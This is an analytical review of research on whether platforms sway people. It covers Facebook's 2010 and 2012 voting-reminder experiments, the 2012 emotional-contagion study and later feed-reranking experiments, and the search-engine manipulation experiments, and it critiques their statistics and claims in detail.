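Facebook ran a new version on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Jones and colleagues expected a smaller effect, because more people vote for president without prompting and the rest hear from many other campaigns. This time Facebook split the message into a banner at the top of the page, with a button and the names of friends who had voted, and News Feed stories about friends who had used the button. Facebook assigned about 96% of users to get both, 1% to get neither, and the rest to get one or the other. Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014) describe the software behind the experiment in *Designing and Deploying Online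 Field Experiments*. They call the experiment an "extension and replication" and show that Facebook also varied the wording of the button, between "I'm a voter" and "I'm voting".

Eligible accounts numbered 254 million, more than the 236 million adults in the country two years earlier, so some people must have had several accounts, or accounts they no longer used. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), the abstract of a conference talk, gives 120 million users, which is probably closer to the number who visited that day. The researchers matched 15.1 million people to voting records from the same 13 states.

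Facebook sent a phone notification to some users in the banner group, which led people to log in who otherwise would not have. Among users who logged in, those with the banner were therefore no longer comparable to those without it, and the researchers noticed that the groups differed in age. They therefore analysed everyone they had matched, including about five million people who never logged in on election day. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the measured effect, since many people in the banner group never saw the banner.

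Turnout was 74.08% among the 14,458,236 people assigned to both parts of the message and 73.91% among the 150,139 assigned to neither. The difference of 0.17 points was not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.40). When Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points and became significant (interval from 0.03 to 0.44).

Adjusting for past voting is standard practice and usually makes an estimate more precise. People who voted last time are likely to vote again, so if chance puts slightly more of them in one group, the raw comparison will be slightly off. But here the interval narrowed only from 0.45 points to 0.41, and it would still have included zero if it had stayed centred on 0.17. The result became significant mainly because the estimate moved. Correcting for a chance imbalance in this way is legitimate, and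 a second method of adjustment gave the same answer. Still, the result would be more convincing if the researchers had publicly committed to the adjustment before seeing the data, and they don't report having done so.

| | 2010, Bond and colleagues | 2012, Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matched users | about 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect | 0.39 points | 0.17 points raw, 0.24 adjusted |
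| Direct effect among people who logged in | 0.39 points | 0.35 points |
| Effect per close friend who got the message | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Close friends per person | about 10 | about 5 |
| Direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Votes through friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The 2012 vote totals come from the same formula. Multiplying an effect of 0.0024 by 14.5 million people and dividing by 0.40 gives about 90,000 votes. For friends, the calculation is 0.001 × 5 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40, or about 180,000 votes. As before, Jones and colleagues assume no effect on voters they couldn't match, who they say far outnumbered the ones they could match.

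The adjusted estimate of the direct effect in 2012, scaled up to allow for people who never logged in, is 0.35 points, close to the 0.39 of 2010. Even with the least favourable figures for each election (a standard error of 0.20 for 2010 and the raw effect for 2012, scaled up in the same way), a rough precision-weighted average is about 0.3 points, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.55. The two experiments together are better evidence for a small direct effect than either is alone.

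The effect through friends also appeared again, but it was smaller. Each close friend who got the banner raised a person's turnout by 0.10 points, and 99% of random reshuffles fell between −0.09 and 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With five close friends per person, this adds up to only 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 in 2010. Part of the drop must come from including people who never logged in, and part may come from a narrower definition of a close friend, now limited to the top tenth of the friends a person had interacted with at all. The total stayed large mostly because the researchers matched more than twice as many users.

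Some of the details are also odd. The banner's estimated effect on the people assigned to it was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Having one close friend with the banner apparently had almost as large an effect as being assigned it. News Feed stories, which showed people directly that their friends had voted, had no detectable effect on recipients' friends. Jones and colleagues point out that those stories had no button and no link to polling places, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of the banner was responsible.

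The 2012 experiment is limited as a replication because Jones, Bond and Fowler had all worked on the first one, and the other two authors, Bakshy and Eckles, were at Facebook. (Eckles is also one of the critics who found the flaw in the 2010 test.) A second election guards against a fluke, but an error in how the team matched voters or defined friends may well affect both results. Jones and colleagues posted their data for others to check, but no independent team appears to have published a reanalysis.

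### Evidence from other turnout experiments

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment without Facebook, but they can compare its results with the effects of other reminders. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American field experiments on turnout. In congressional and presidential elections, ordinary letters raised turnout by an average of 0.28 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.43. Letters that used social pressure, such as mentioning that voting is a public record, raised it by 1.38 points, though this figure comes from only five experiments. Compared with these results, an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 points from a Facebook message with friends' faces is quite believable. Mann and Haenschen warn that the set of experiments is incomplete, because null results often go unpublished and campaigns keep their most effective tactics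 secret. They can't tell which way this biases the averages, or by how much.

Tests of paid social media ads have been less encouraging. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials in which ads failed to increase registration, and cites several earlier studies in which online ads had no average effect on turnout. But an ad that users scroll past is a weaker treatment than a notice from Facebook at the top of the page.

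*A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Increase Voter Registration* also found a gap between clicking and voting. Before the 2024 presidential election, it tested ten psychological techniques on 12,896 Americans who were eligible to vote but not registered. Eight made people more likely to say they intended to vote, and five got more of them to click through to a registration website, but none significantly increased registration or turnout.

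Evidence on whether reminders to vote also affect recipients' friends and family is mixed. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) found that a text-message reminder to young Finns before the 2022 county elections raised turnout by about 0.9 percentage points, mostly among people who were unlikely to vote. Some of the effect spread to others in the recipients' households. This supports the idea that a reminder can influence people who never received it, though a household is a much closer group than ten Facebook friends.

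In the United States, *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* tested text messages that people sent to their own friends before the 2018 elections. It estimated that the messages raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, but with a very wide margin of error. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024) came closer to testing the chain of influence that Facebook's researchers described. Volunteers had pledged to remind up to five friends to vote, and the researchers prompted some of the volunteers to do it. The prompt barely changed turnout among either the volunteers or their friends.

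*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) used language models to simulate 19,785 voters and showed them versions of the 2010 message. The message with friends' votes raised simulated turnout by 5.6% on average and the purely informational one by 1.2%, the same order as in the original experiment. But 5.6% is many times the effect on real voters, and the models' training data may well have included accounts of the 2010 experiment.

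## Did a changed News Feed change how people felt?

Facebook's emotion experiment very slightly changed which words people wrote. It is much less certain that their feelings changed, because the researchers inferred feelings from word counts and didn't ask anyone how they felt. Outside researchers did ask in later experiments, and their results suggest that a feed can make people angrier or sadder while they are reading it, but conflict on whether any change in mood lasts.

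### What Facebook withheld and what people wrote

Facebook ran two simultaneous experiments for a week in January 2012, one cutting positive posts from users' feeds and the other cutting negative ones. Kramer and colleagues sorted the posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that checks each word against fixed lists. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list, which made 46.8% of posts positive and 22.4% negative. Because software did all the sorting, the researchers never read the posts.

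Facebook withheld a larger share of these posts from some users than from others. Positive posts were twice as common as negative ones, so withholding 10% of positive posts removed twice as many posts from a feed as withholding 10% of negative ones. The researchers therefore gave each experiment its own comparison group. If a user stood to lose 10% of positive posts, a comparison user lost 4.68% of all posts at random. For negative posts, the comparison user lost 2.24%. Without these groups, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of seeing fewer posts for an effect of seeing fewer emotional posts.

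Of the 689,003 users, about 620,000 wrote at least one status update that week, roughly 155,000 in each of the four groups. The researchers also ran LIWC on those updates to get each person's percentages of positive and negative words. The groups had not differed on either percentage the week before. The analysis gave more weight to people who stood to lose more posts from their News Feeds.

| Posts cut | Words counted | Change (points) | Change per 1,000 words | t | d: printed / implied by t | P: printed / implied by t |
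|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −1.0 | −5.63 | 0.02 / 0.02 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | +0.4 | 2.71 | 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.007 / 0.007 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −0.7 | −5.51 | 0.02 / 0.02 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | +0.6 | 2.19 | 0.008 / 0.008 | < 0.003 / 0.03 |

The average participant wrote about 200 words that week. At that rate, someone shown fewer positive posts would write one fewer positive word every five weeks and one more negative word about every three months.

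Two of the printed figures are wrong. The *t* value is the effect divided by its standard error, and for two groups of equal size

d ≈ 2t / √n,

where n is the number of people in both groups together. With t = 2.71 and n of about 310,000, d comes to 0.01, ten times the printed 0.001. The same formula reproduces the other three values of d. The *P* value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the change to the feed had done nothing, and for t = 2.19 it is about 0.03, whereas the paper prints "P < 0.003". Both errors look like a stray zero. One makes an effect look smaller than it was, and the other makes the evidence look stronger.

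The paper's closing argument relies on the misprinted d. Kramer and colleagues write that even an effect of 0.001 "at Facebook's scale is not negligible", because in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in status updates. The effect was larger than they thought, though whether a total like that matters much is a separate question.

People also wrote less. Those who lost positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their comparison group, and those who lost negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Kramer and colleagues call this a withdrawal effect, and because of it they analysed percentages of words instead of counts. For people who lost positive posts, this drop was larger than the emotional contagion named in the study's title. They wrote one fewer positive word per thousand, which is a drop of about 2%, since positive words made up a little over 5%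 of what the average user wrote.

The paper overstates how certain the withdrawal effect is. Its statistical model assumes independent events, but words cluster, and some people write far more than others. The model puts the difference between the two drops 78 standard errors from zero, which is not believable for groups of this size. If the standard deviation of how much people wrote were, say, twice the average, the standard error of each drop would be about 0.7 percentage points. The 3.3% drop would still be highly statistically significant, but the 0.3% drop would no longer be significant.

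### From words to feelings

Kramer and colleagues conclude that the emotions friends express online "influence our own moods". That is a claim about feelings, but people's words could have changed for several reasons while their feelings stayed the same.

LIWC counts words one at a time, so "I am not happy" scores one positive word. PsyPost's *Facebook emotions can be viral but aren't very contagious* gives the example "I would love you to be quiet". A similar project that tracks Twitter's mood by counting words recorded a low point on the day the television series *Lost* ended, apparently because "lost" was on its list of sad words. One misread word can decide the score of a short status update, and HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* reports John Grohol's objection that researchers first tested LIWC on diaries and other long, personal texts.

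These mistakes probably didn't produce the result. Facebook assigned people at random, so sarcasm and negation should have been equally common in every group. Misread words usually make a real difference between groups harder to detect and seldom create a false one.

Imitation is a more serious problem. Language Jones' *Facebook's "Emotional Contagion" Study Design*, a 2014 linguistics blog post, pointed out that someone who has just read the word "sad" may use it more readily without feeling any sadder. People may also match the tone of their feed because their friends seem to expect it. Kramer and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that copying might explain why people who saw fewer positive words wrote fewer of them, but can't explain why the same people also wrote more negative words. They concede that copying may account for part of the effect on the kind of words that was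 reduced in the feed.

The reply depends on the two weakest results in the table, one of which has a P value of 0.03. It may also be wrong about what people saw. Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, argued in *Information, Communication & Society* in 2016 that the outcry over consent, which led Verma to publish an expression of concern, drew attention away from this flaw.

If Facebook withholds half the positive posts from a feed of 47 positive posts, 22 negative posts and 31 that are neither, about 77 posts remain, and the negative share rises from 22% to 29%. In the comparison group, which lost the same number of posts at random, negative posts still make up 22%. So people who saw fewer positive posts also saw a higher share of negative ones. Copying alone would then lead them to write more negative words, although Kramer and colleagues said copying could not have this effect.

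This arithmetic assumes that no post is both positive and negative. Kramer told Panger by email that some posts were both, but did not know how many. Cutting positive posts also removed the negative words in these mixed posts, so it made the feed more negative only if fewer than about 10.5% of all posts (46.8% × 22.4%) were mixed. Above that share, it made the feed less negative. Panger assumes the share was lower, partly because users' own posts became more negative, but that argument is circular when the question is why they became more negative. Until Facebook settles the matter by publishing the share of mixed posts, imitation remains a possible explanation.

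Kramer and colleagues also considered whether people were reacting to their friends' news rather than their emotions. Bad news usually affects people more than good news does, so if news explained the result, they argue, negative posts should have had the larger effect. The two effects were about the same size (P = 0.72 for a difference). The argument is sensible, but imitation would also produce effects of equal size, so it doesn't answer the main objection.

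Tact may also keep some feelings out of people's posts. A person who envies a friend's holiday is unlikely to say so in a status update that the friend will read. Other research by Facebook suggests that people do consider their audience. *Once more with feeling*, an analysis of millions of posts that users had tagged with a feeling, found that people with larger and more varied networks of friends shared fewer emotions. The researchers behind the 2012 experiment hoped to address a worry that friends' cheerful posts make readers feel worse about their own lives. They took the fall in positive words among people who saw fewer cheerful posts as evidence against it, but the experiment could not have detected envy that people kept private.

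### Do word counts track mood at all?

Researchers can check this by asking people how they feel and comparing the answers with what they post. Panger (2017) did so in a doctoral dissertation, *Emotion in Social Media*, with 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users, who reported their feelings about three times a day for a week and also rated the emotions in their own recent posts. Those ratings had a modest correlation with mood, so posts do reflect how people feel to some extent. But when LIWC scored the same posts, the correlation with mood was 0.09 on Facebook and 0.06 on Twitter (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and neither was distinguishable from zero.

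Other studies also found that the emotion words people post are a poor measure of how they feel. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (Beasley and Mason, 2015) compared word counts with reported emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings through the day, and found that these feelings and the use of emotion words on Facebook did not predict each other.

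Kross and colleagues then simulated what would happen with much more data. The relationships became statistically significant, but three of the six models had them in the wrong direction, so that happier people, for example, would use fewer happy words. A sample as large as Facebook's therefore doesn't correct for a poor measure. Human judges who read the posts did much better than the word counts, and their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt.

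The 2014 paper offers weak support for using LIWC. Kramer and colleagues say that it correlates with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being, and cite three earlier studies. Panger reviewed these studies and found little support for the claim. In one, an experiment led by Guillory, LIWC scores did not distinguish groups conveying negative emotion from groups conveying neutral emotion. Kramer's earlier work had found a correlation of 0.17 between word counts and satisfaction with life, which is not the same as mood.

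Defenders of the experiment can correctly point out that these studies compare one person with another, whereas Facebook compared two large random groups. A measure that is nearly useless for judging an individual's mood can still detect a shift in a group's average. But if the feed affected people's words only by affecting their moods, and word counts correlate with mood at 0.1 to 0.2, then mood would have to move by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for words to move by 0.02 (0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2).

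That is a lot for a week of missing posts. In an experiment cited in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), giving up Facebook entirely for four weeks before the 2018 US elections improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Either hiding some emotional posts affected mood as much as quitting the site, or much of the change in wording had another cause. The calculation is rough, since a correlation between people need not match the effect of mood on any one person's words, but imitation seems the more likely explanation for much of the result.

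### Why nobody outside Facebook can repeat it

Only Facebook can alter the feeds of several hundred thousand people without their knowledge. Outside researchers have to recruit volunteers and tell them something about the study, and they can't recruit enough people to detect effects as small as those in the experiment. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.02, according to a standard calculation. It takes about 245,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.008, the smallest effect in the experiment once the misprint is corrected.

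Rechecking the original data is also hard. The paper offers per-user totals and anonymised results "upon request", so Facebook decides who sees them. Even Facebook could not repeat the study exactly, because its ranking system and its users have changed since 2012.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, didn't need the platform's permission because they used a browser extension, which volunteers install like an ad blocker. When a volunteer opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays them in a new order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, explains how other researchers can build their own extension. The extension works only in a web browser, so it can't reorder feeds in phone apps, where people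 do most of their scrolling. But it lets researchers put questions directly in the feed, which Facebook did not do in 2012.

### Experiments that asked people how they felt

Piccardi and colleagues, including Hancock, who co-wrote the Facebook study, recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. This time everyone gave consent. The researchers used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds. From time to time, participants rated a feeling from 0 to 100 on a slider that appeared among the posts.

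People who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad than their comparison group, according to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). People who saw more hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder than theirs. All four 95% intervals exclude zero, though some only narrowly. The interval for increased sadness runs from 1 to nearly 8 points. About three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

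This is better evidence than the 2012 study that changing a feed can change how people feel, because it doesn't depend on what people chose to write. But it only captures reactions within moments of reading, since the researchers placed the slider next to a hostile post, or where one would have been. In a survey after the experiment about emotions over the previous week, the differences were no longer significant. That survey used a coarse five-point scale and might have missed a small effect, but Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

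It is also unclear whether readers caught an emotion from the writer. A post accusing the other party of wrecking the country might anger readers because its writer is angry, or because they believe the accusation. On X, removing hostile posts did not make readers calmer or more excited. In the Facebook study, people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. If those words had reflected better moods, some sign of improved mood might have been expected on X too. The posts and platforms were different, so this is only a hint.

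Another hint comes from Panger's participants, who rated their Facebook posts as more positive and more energetic than their daily lives. If emotions passed readily from posts to readers, people should have felt livelier while browsing. Instead, they felt less active and more bored than at other times, and very slightly less positive, though people may open Facebook because they are bored. When Panger compared browsing Facebook with other uses of a phone or computer, the difference in how positive people felt was too small to distinguish from zero.

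Two longer experiments measured mental health instead of passing moods. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues followed 664 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Some of the comparison group had a matching share of posts hidden at random, as in the Facebook study.

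Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse, contrary to what a simple theory of contagion would predict. Symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard medical questionnaires, rose by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.05), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no effect. People whose toxic posts were hidden from their feeds also reported more loneliness, and the harm was greater among those who saw more posts from ordinary users than from big accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that unpleasant posts are often part of a reader's social life, so hiding them removes social contact as well as hostility.

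This surprising result comes from a small sample and needs repeating. In its favour, the effect was similar in two separate waves and was still there at twelve weeks. It might also help explain the withdrawal effect of 2012, if people who see less of what their friends feel have less reason to join in.

A much larger experiment did not find the same harm. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 users of the same three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. It found no effect on well-being across the five systems combined, although users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). Most of that decline came from two systems that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The two teams had built their software together, so a technical fault in one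 study probably doesn't explain the different results. A likelier reason is that only one of the five systems moved toxic posts down the feed, and it did not hide them.

In both reranking experiments, political feelings were easier to shift than mood. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and found that it rose by 2.1 degrees among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among those who saw more. These differences remained in the final survey, after the differences in anger and sadness had disappeared. Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Warmth towards a party is an attitude rather than a value, but it is closer to a value than mood is.

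## Do biased search rankings change votes?

Several experiments have found that slanted search rankings can change which candidate people say they prefer, at least for the few minutes between reading and answering, and chance doesn't explain the finding. But the effect is much smaller than the commonly quoted figures of 20% and 80% suggest, and it was weakest among people who were familiar with the candidates. None of the experimenters checked how anyone voted.

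### The same pages in a different order

In all five of their 2015 experiments, Epstein and Robertson gave participants short biographies of the candidates and asked them to vote. Participants then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, the researchers' mock search engine, before voting again. Kadoodle offered 30 real web pages about the election, six per results page.

For the Australian election, three independent raters scored how strongly each web page favoured Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott. One group of participants saw the pages ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. In India, three groups saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi respectively, with no control group.

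People used Kadoodle much as they use a real search engine. In San Diego, the share of clicks at each position closely matched that in about 300 million real clicks (a correlation of 0.90), and participants spent most of their time on the first page of results. In the first experiment, all six results on that page favoured the same candidate, so anyone who stopped there had read only one side.

In that experiment, a quarter of the people shown slanted rankings noticed the slant. Epstein and Robertson then disguised it by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to fourth place, and in the next experiment to third. With the second disguise, nobody in San Diego showed awareness of the slant. However, they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, which they admit probably missed some who had noticed.

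### What a VMP of 48% means

| Experiment | People shown a slanted ranking | Backed the favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Net share of people moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

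Vote manipulation power (VMP) is the percentage increase in the number of people backing the candidate their ranking favoured. In the first experiment, Gillard's supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group of 34 whose ranking favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose ranking favoured him. The combined total rose from 31 to 46, a VMP of 48% (15/31).

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this calculation adds together shifts towards opposite candidates. A real manipulator would favour one of them, and neither Gillard nor Abbott gained 15 votes. Zweig would rather divide each candidate's gain by the size of the group, or by the number of people who had first chosen someone else. By the second method, Gillard won over 14 of 26 people and Abbott 1 of 11. Across the three San Diego experiments, the averages were 49% for Gillard and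 26% for Abbott, so the result depended heavily on which candidate was promoted.

The denominator of VMP is a bigger problem than combining the two groups. VMP combines them in both the numerator and the denominator, so it doesn't count anyone twice. But the denominator includes only people who already backed the favoured candidate, who are about half the participants in a two-way race and a third in a three-way race. VMP is therefore about two or three times the share of participants who moved. In the first experiment, the 15 people who moved were 48% of the 31 who already backed the favoured candidate, but only 22% of the 68 who saw a slanted ranking.

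Combining the groups by adding their shifts also cancels out any advantage the web pages give one candidate regardless of their order. In the US online experiment, which had 700 people in each group, Gillard gained 172 supporters when the ranking favoured her, and Abbott gained 88 when it favoured him. But Gillard also gained 44 in the control group. Subtracting those 44 from her gain and adding them to his gives 128 and 132, so the ranking itself moved about 18% of people toward Gillard and 19% toward Abbott. Zweig complains that Epstein and Robertson never use the control groups as a baseline, though doing so here would have helped their case.

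VMP is still a bad number to quote to the public, because it sounds like a share of voters but isn't one. Zweig shows this with three imaginary groups of 600 people. In each, the favoured candidate goes from 200 supporters to 420, a VMP of 110%.

### Where the 20% and the 80% come from

In India, each group saw a search ranking that favoured one candidate. In the group that favoured him, Gandhi's supporters rose from 115 to 144, Kejriwal's from 183 to 199 and Modi's from 430 to 462. Zweig divides these gains by the size of each group and gets 2% to 4%. The gains are 3% to 10% of the people in each group who had first chosen another candidate.

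These gains are small but probably not due to chance. The published figures imply that 133 people switched to the candidate their ranking favoured and 56 switched away. If the ranking had no effect, the two numbers should have been about equal, but the gap of 77 is more than five standard errors from zero.

VMP also understates how much weaker the effect was in India. VMP fell 3.5-fold, from 37.1% in the US online experiment to 10.6% in the Indian one, but the share of people moved fell fivefold, from 18.6% to 3.6%. Familiarity with the candidates probably explains much of the difference between the countries. Indian participants rated their familiarity with the three men at about 8 out of 10. Among the Americans, VMP was 38.7% for those who knew little about the Australian candidates and 19.3% for those who said they knew them well.

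Zweig describes the 2% to 4% as a share of all voters, because she doubts that people who knew the candidates so well were undecided. Epstein and Robertson say they recruited only undecided voters. If they did, the percentage applies only to undecided voters who look up candidates online, and the share of the whole electorate would be much smaller.

Epstein and Robertson nevertheless claim in the paper's opening summary that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". The American experiments produced a VMP above 20%, but in India they reached 19.8% only by removing the 56 people who had switched away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search company could learn which voters react badly to a slanted ranking and not show it to them.

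They identified those 56 people only after seeing how they had voted, so no company could pick them out in advance. Removing them would also create an apparent effect where there was none. Suppose the ranking did nothing, and 56 people switched toward the favored candidate and 56 switched away for reasons of their own. VMP would be zero, but after dropping everyone who switched away, it would be 56/672, or 8.3%. The valid figure for India is 10.6%.

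The 80% figure comes from a small subgroup in the US online experiment, people who called themselves moderate Republicans. (Zweig places it in India, where the highest figure was 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala.) The confidence interval for the 80% figure is wide, 62.5% to 97.5%, because the subgroup was so small. Epstein and Robertson calculated their intervals as if VMP were a simple proportion of the people who backed the favoured candidate before the search. With that formula, an interval this wide means that about 20 people in the subgroup backed the candidate before the search and about 36 did afterward.

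Epstein and Robertson also looked at many subgroups, by age, sex, income, religion, marital status and politics. Zweig compares this to throwing a fair die until a long run of sixes turns up. The more small groups a researcher checks, the more extreme the highest result will be, even if everyone is equally easy to influence. They themselves call the groups "somewhat arbitrary", but Epstein has repeated the figure in public without that warning, as the share of voters who can be shifted "in some demographic groups".

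### From a shift in preferences to a winning margin

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest lead that a search company could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP.

Here W is the winning margin as a share of all voters, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those online voters who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 2%. According to the paper, nearly a quarter of national elections worldwide end with a margin below 3%.

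Zweig rejects the formula because Epstein and Robertson define its VMP term as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. That definition is wrong, but the formula still gives the right margin in a two-way race. Suppose 1,000 undecided voters start out evenly split and VMP is 20%. The favoured candidate goes from 500 votes to 600, and the rival drops from 500 to 400. Only 10% of the voters have switched, but each switch widens the gap by two votes, so the lead is 200 votes, or 20% of the 1,000.

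The formula for W works less well with three candidates. Epstein and Robertson put W in a three-way race at 75% to 100% of its two-way value. For the Indian participants, who were all online and supposedly all undecided, that means a margin of 8 to 10.6 points. But the favoured candidates gained only 3.6 points on average. Even if all those votes had come from one rival, the margin would have changed by only 7.2 points. The formula apparently assumes that the favoured candidate starts with half the undecided vote.

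The paper ends with a supposedly cautious example, in which 60% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 20%. This gives a margin of 1.2%, five times the 0.24% margin in Australia's 2010 election. If the share of undecided voters who switched were instead the share who actually did so in India, about 0.2% of votes would change hands and the margin would shift by at most 0.4 points. That could still decide an election as close as Australia's, but very few elections are that close.

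All this assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the slanted ranking, and that the effect lasts until they vote. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may be temporary, since preference changes in the laboratory sometimes fade within hours. They speculate that a real company could make up for this by showing voters slanted results hundreds or thousands of times.

Epstein has since tested a small part of that idea. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) showed undecided voters similarly biased content on three simulated platforms in turn. Compared with the start, the number choosing the favoured candidate was 42.4% higher after the first platform, 56.5% higher after the second and 66.7% higher after the third. The platforms imitated Google, Alexa and X, and 536 people took part, according to a conference summary by Epstein,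 Newland and Peeler (2024).

The researchers call the effect additive, but each exposure added less than the one before (42, 14 and 10 points). If this pattern continued, hundreds of exposures would not have hundreds of times the effect of one. A related paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, also reports larger shifts from repeated exposure. However, a larger shift does not necessarily last longer, and an election campaign would need the effect both to accumulate and to last.

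### Repeats by the same team

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson, David Lazer and Christo Wilson repeated the US online experiment with a new election. Lazer and Wilson, both of Northeastern University, had not worked on the original. In the days before the British election of May 2015, the four researchers recruited 3,600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants, about 86% of whom lived in the United States and 11% in India, chose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband.

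VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. The 800 people shown slanted rankings without a warning switched to the favoured candidate 182 times and away 29 times, a net shift of 19%. This is good evidence that the result recurs with the same kind of participants and the same mock search engine, but it doesn't make the result more realistic. Epstein and colleagues filled the rankings with the most one-sided pages they could find, and participants could not type their own searches. Most participants also could not vote in Britain. The researchers describe the result as an upper bound.

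They also tested warnings. Some participants saw a banner naming the candidate their results favoured. Others saw the banner and a label beside each result.

| Topic and warning | VMP | Net share of people moved |
|---|---|---|
| UK election, no warning | 39.0% | 19.1% |
| UK election, banner | 22.1% | 11.0% |
| UK election, banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| Artificial intelligence, no warning | 25.0% | 12.6% |
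| Fracking, no warning | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| Sexual orientation, no warning | 17.8% | 9.5% |

The warning banner cut the effect by more than two-fifths, and the banner with labels cut it by nearly two-thirds. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, people who noticed the slant shifted at least as much as those who didn't. The same was true in the repeat when there was no warning (67.9% for those who noticed, 36.8% for those who didn't). But people who notice a slant unprompted may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the warning results are better evidence of whether openness protects people, and they show that it does so partially.

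Participants who saw the labels as well as the banner spent more of their time on lower-ranked pages, which probably explains why the labels helped. The banner alone did not significantly change which pages people spent time on. Epstein and colleagues report that only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed the effect altogether, which is nearly true by definition because such a ranking favours neither candidate.

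In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested topics other than elections. They asked each of 1,137 Americans one of three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. VMP, which they rename "manipulation power", ranged from 17.8% to 30.9%. The shift was smallest for sexual orientation, the topic participants knew most about, which fits the smaller shifts found for familiar candidates.

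Epstein and Li's results don't show that biased rankings can change opinions about anything at all, because the study excluded everyone who said they had strong beliefs about the topic. Epstein and Li also did not disguise the bias, and between 29% and half of the participants noticed it. Their data date from March 2016, and they did not test whether the new opinions lasted. The exclusion and the lack of follow-up leave a serious gap in the evidence on value shaping, because people tend to feel strongly about their values and keep them for years.

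### Does the order matter, or what people read?

A slanted ranking could influence people in two ways. In an *exposure effect*, people read more pages on one side and adopt the view that most of those pages take. In an *order effect*, people give more weight to a page because it ranks high, even if they read both sides equally. Experiments with Kadoodle couldn't separate the two effects because its first page of results was almost entirely on one side.

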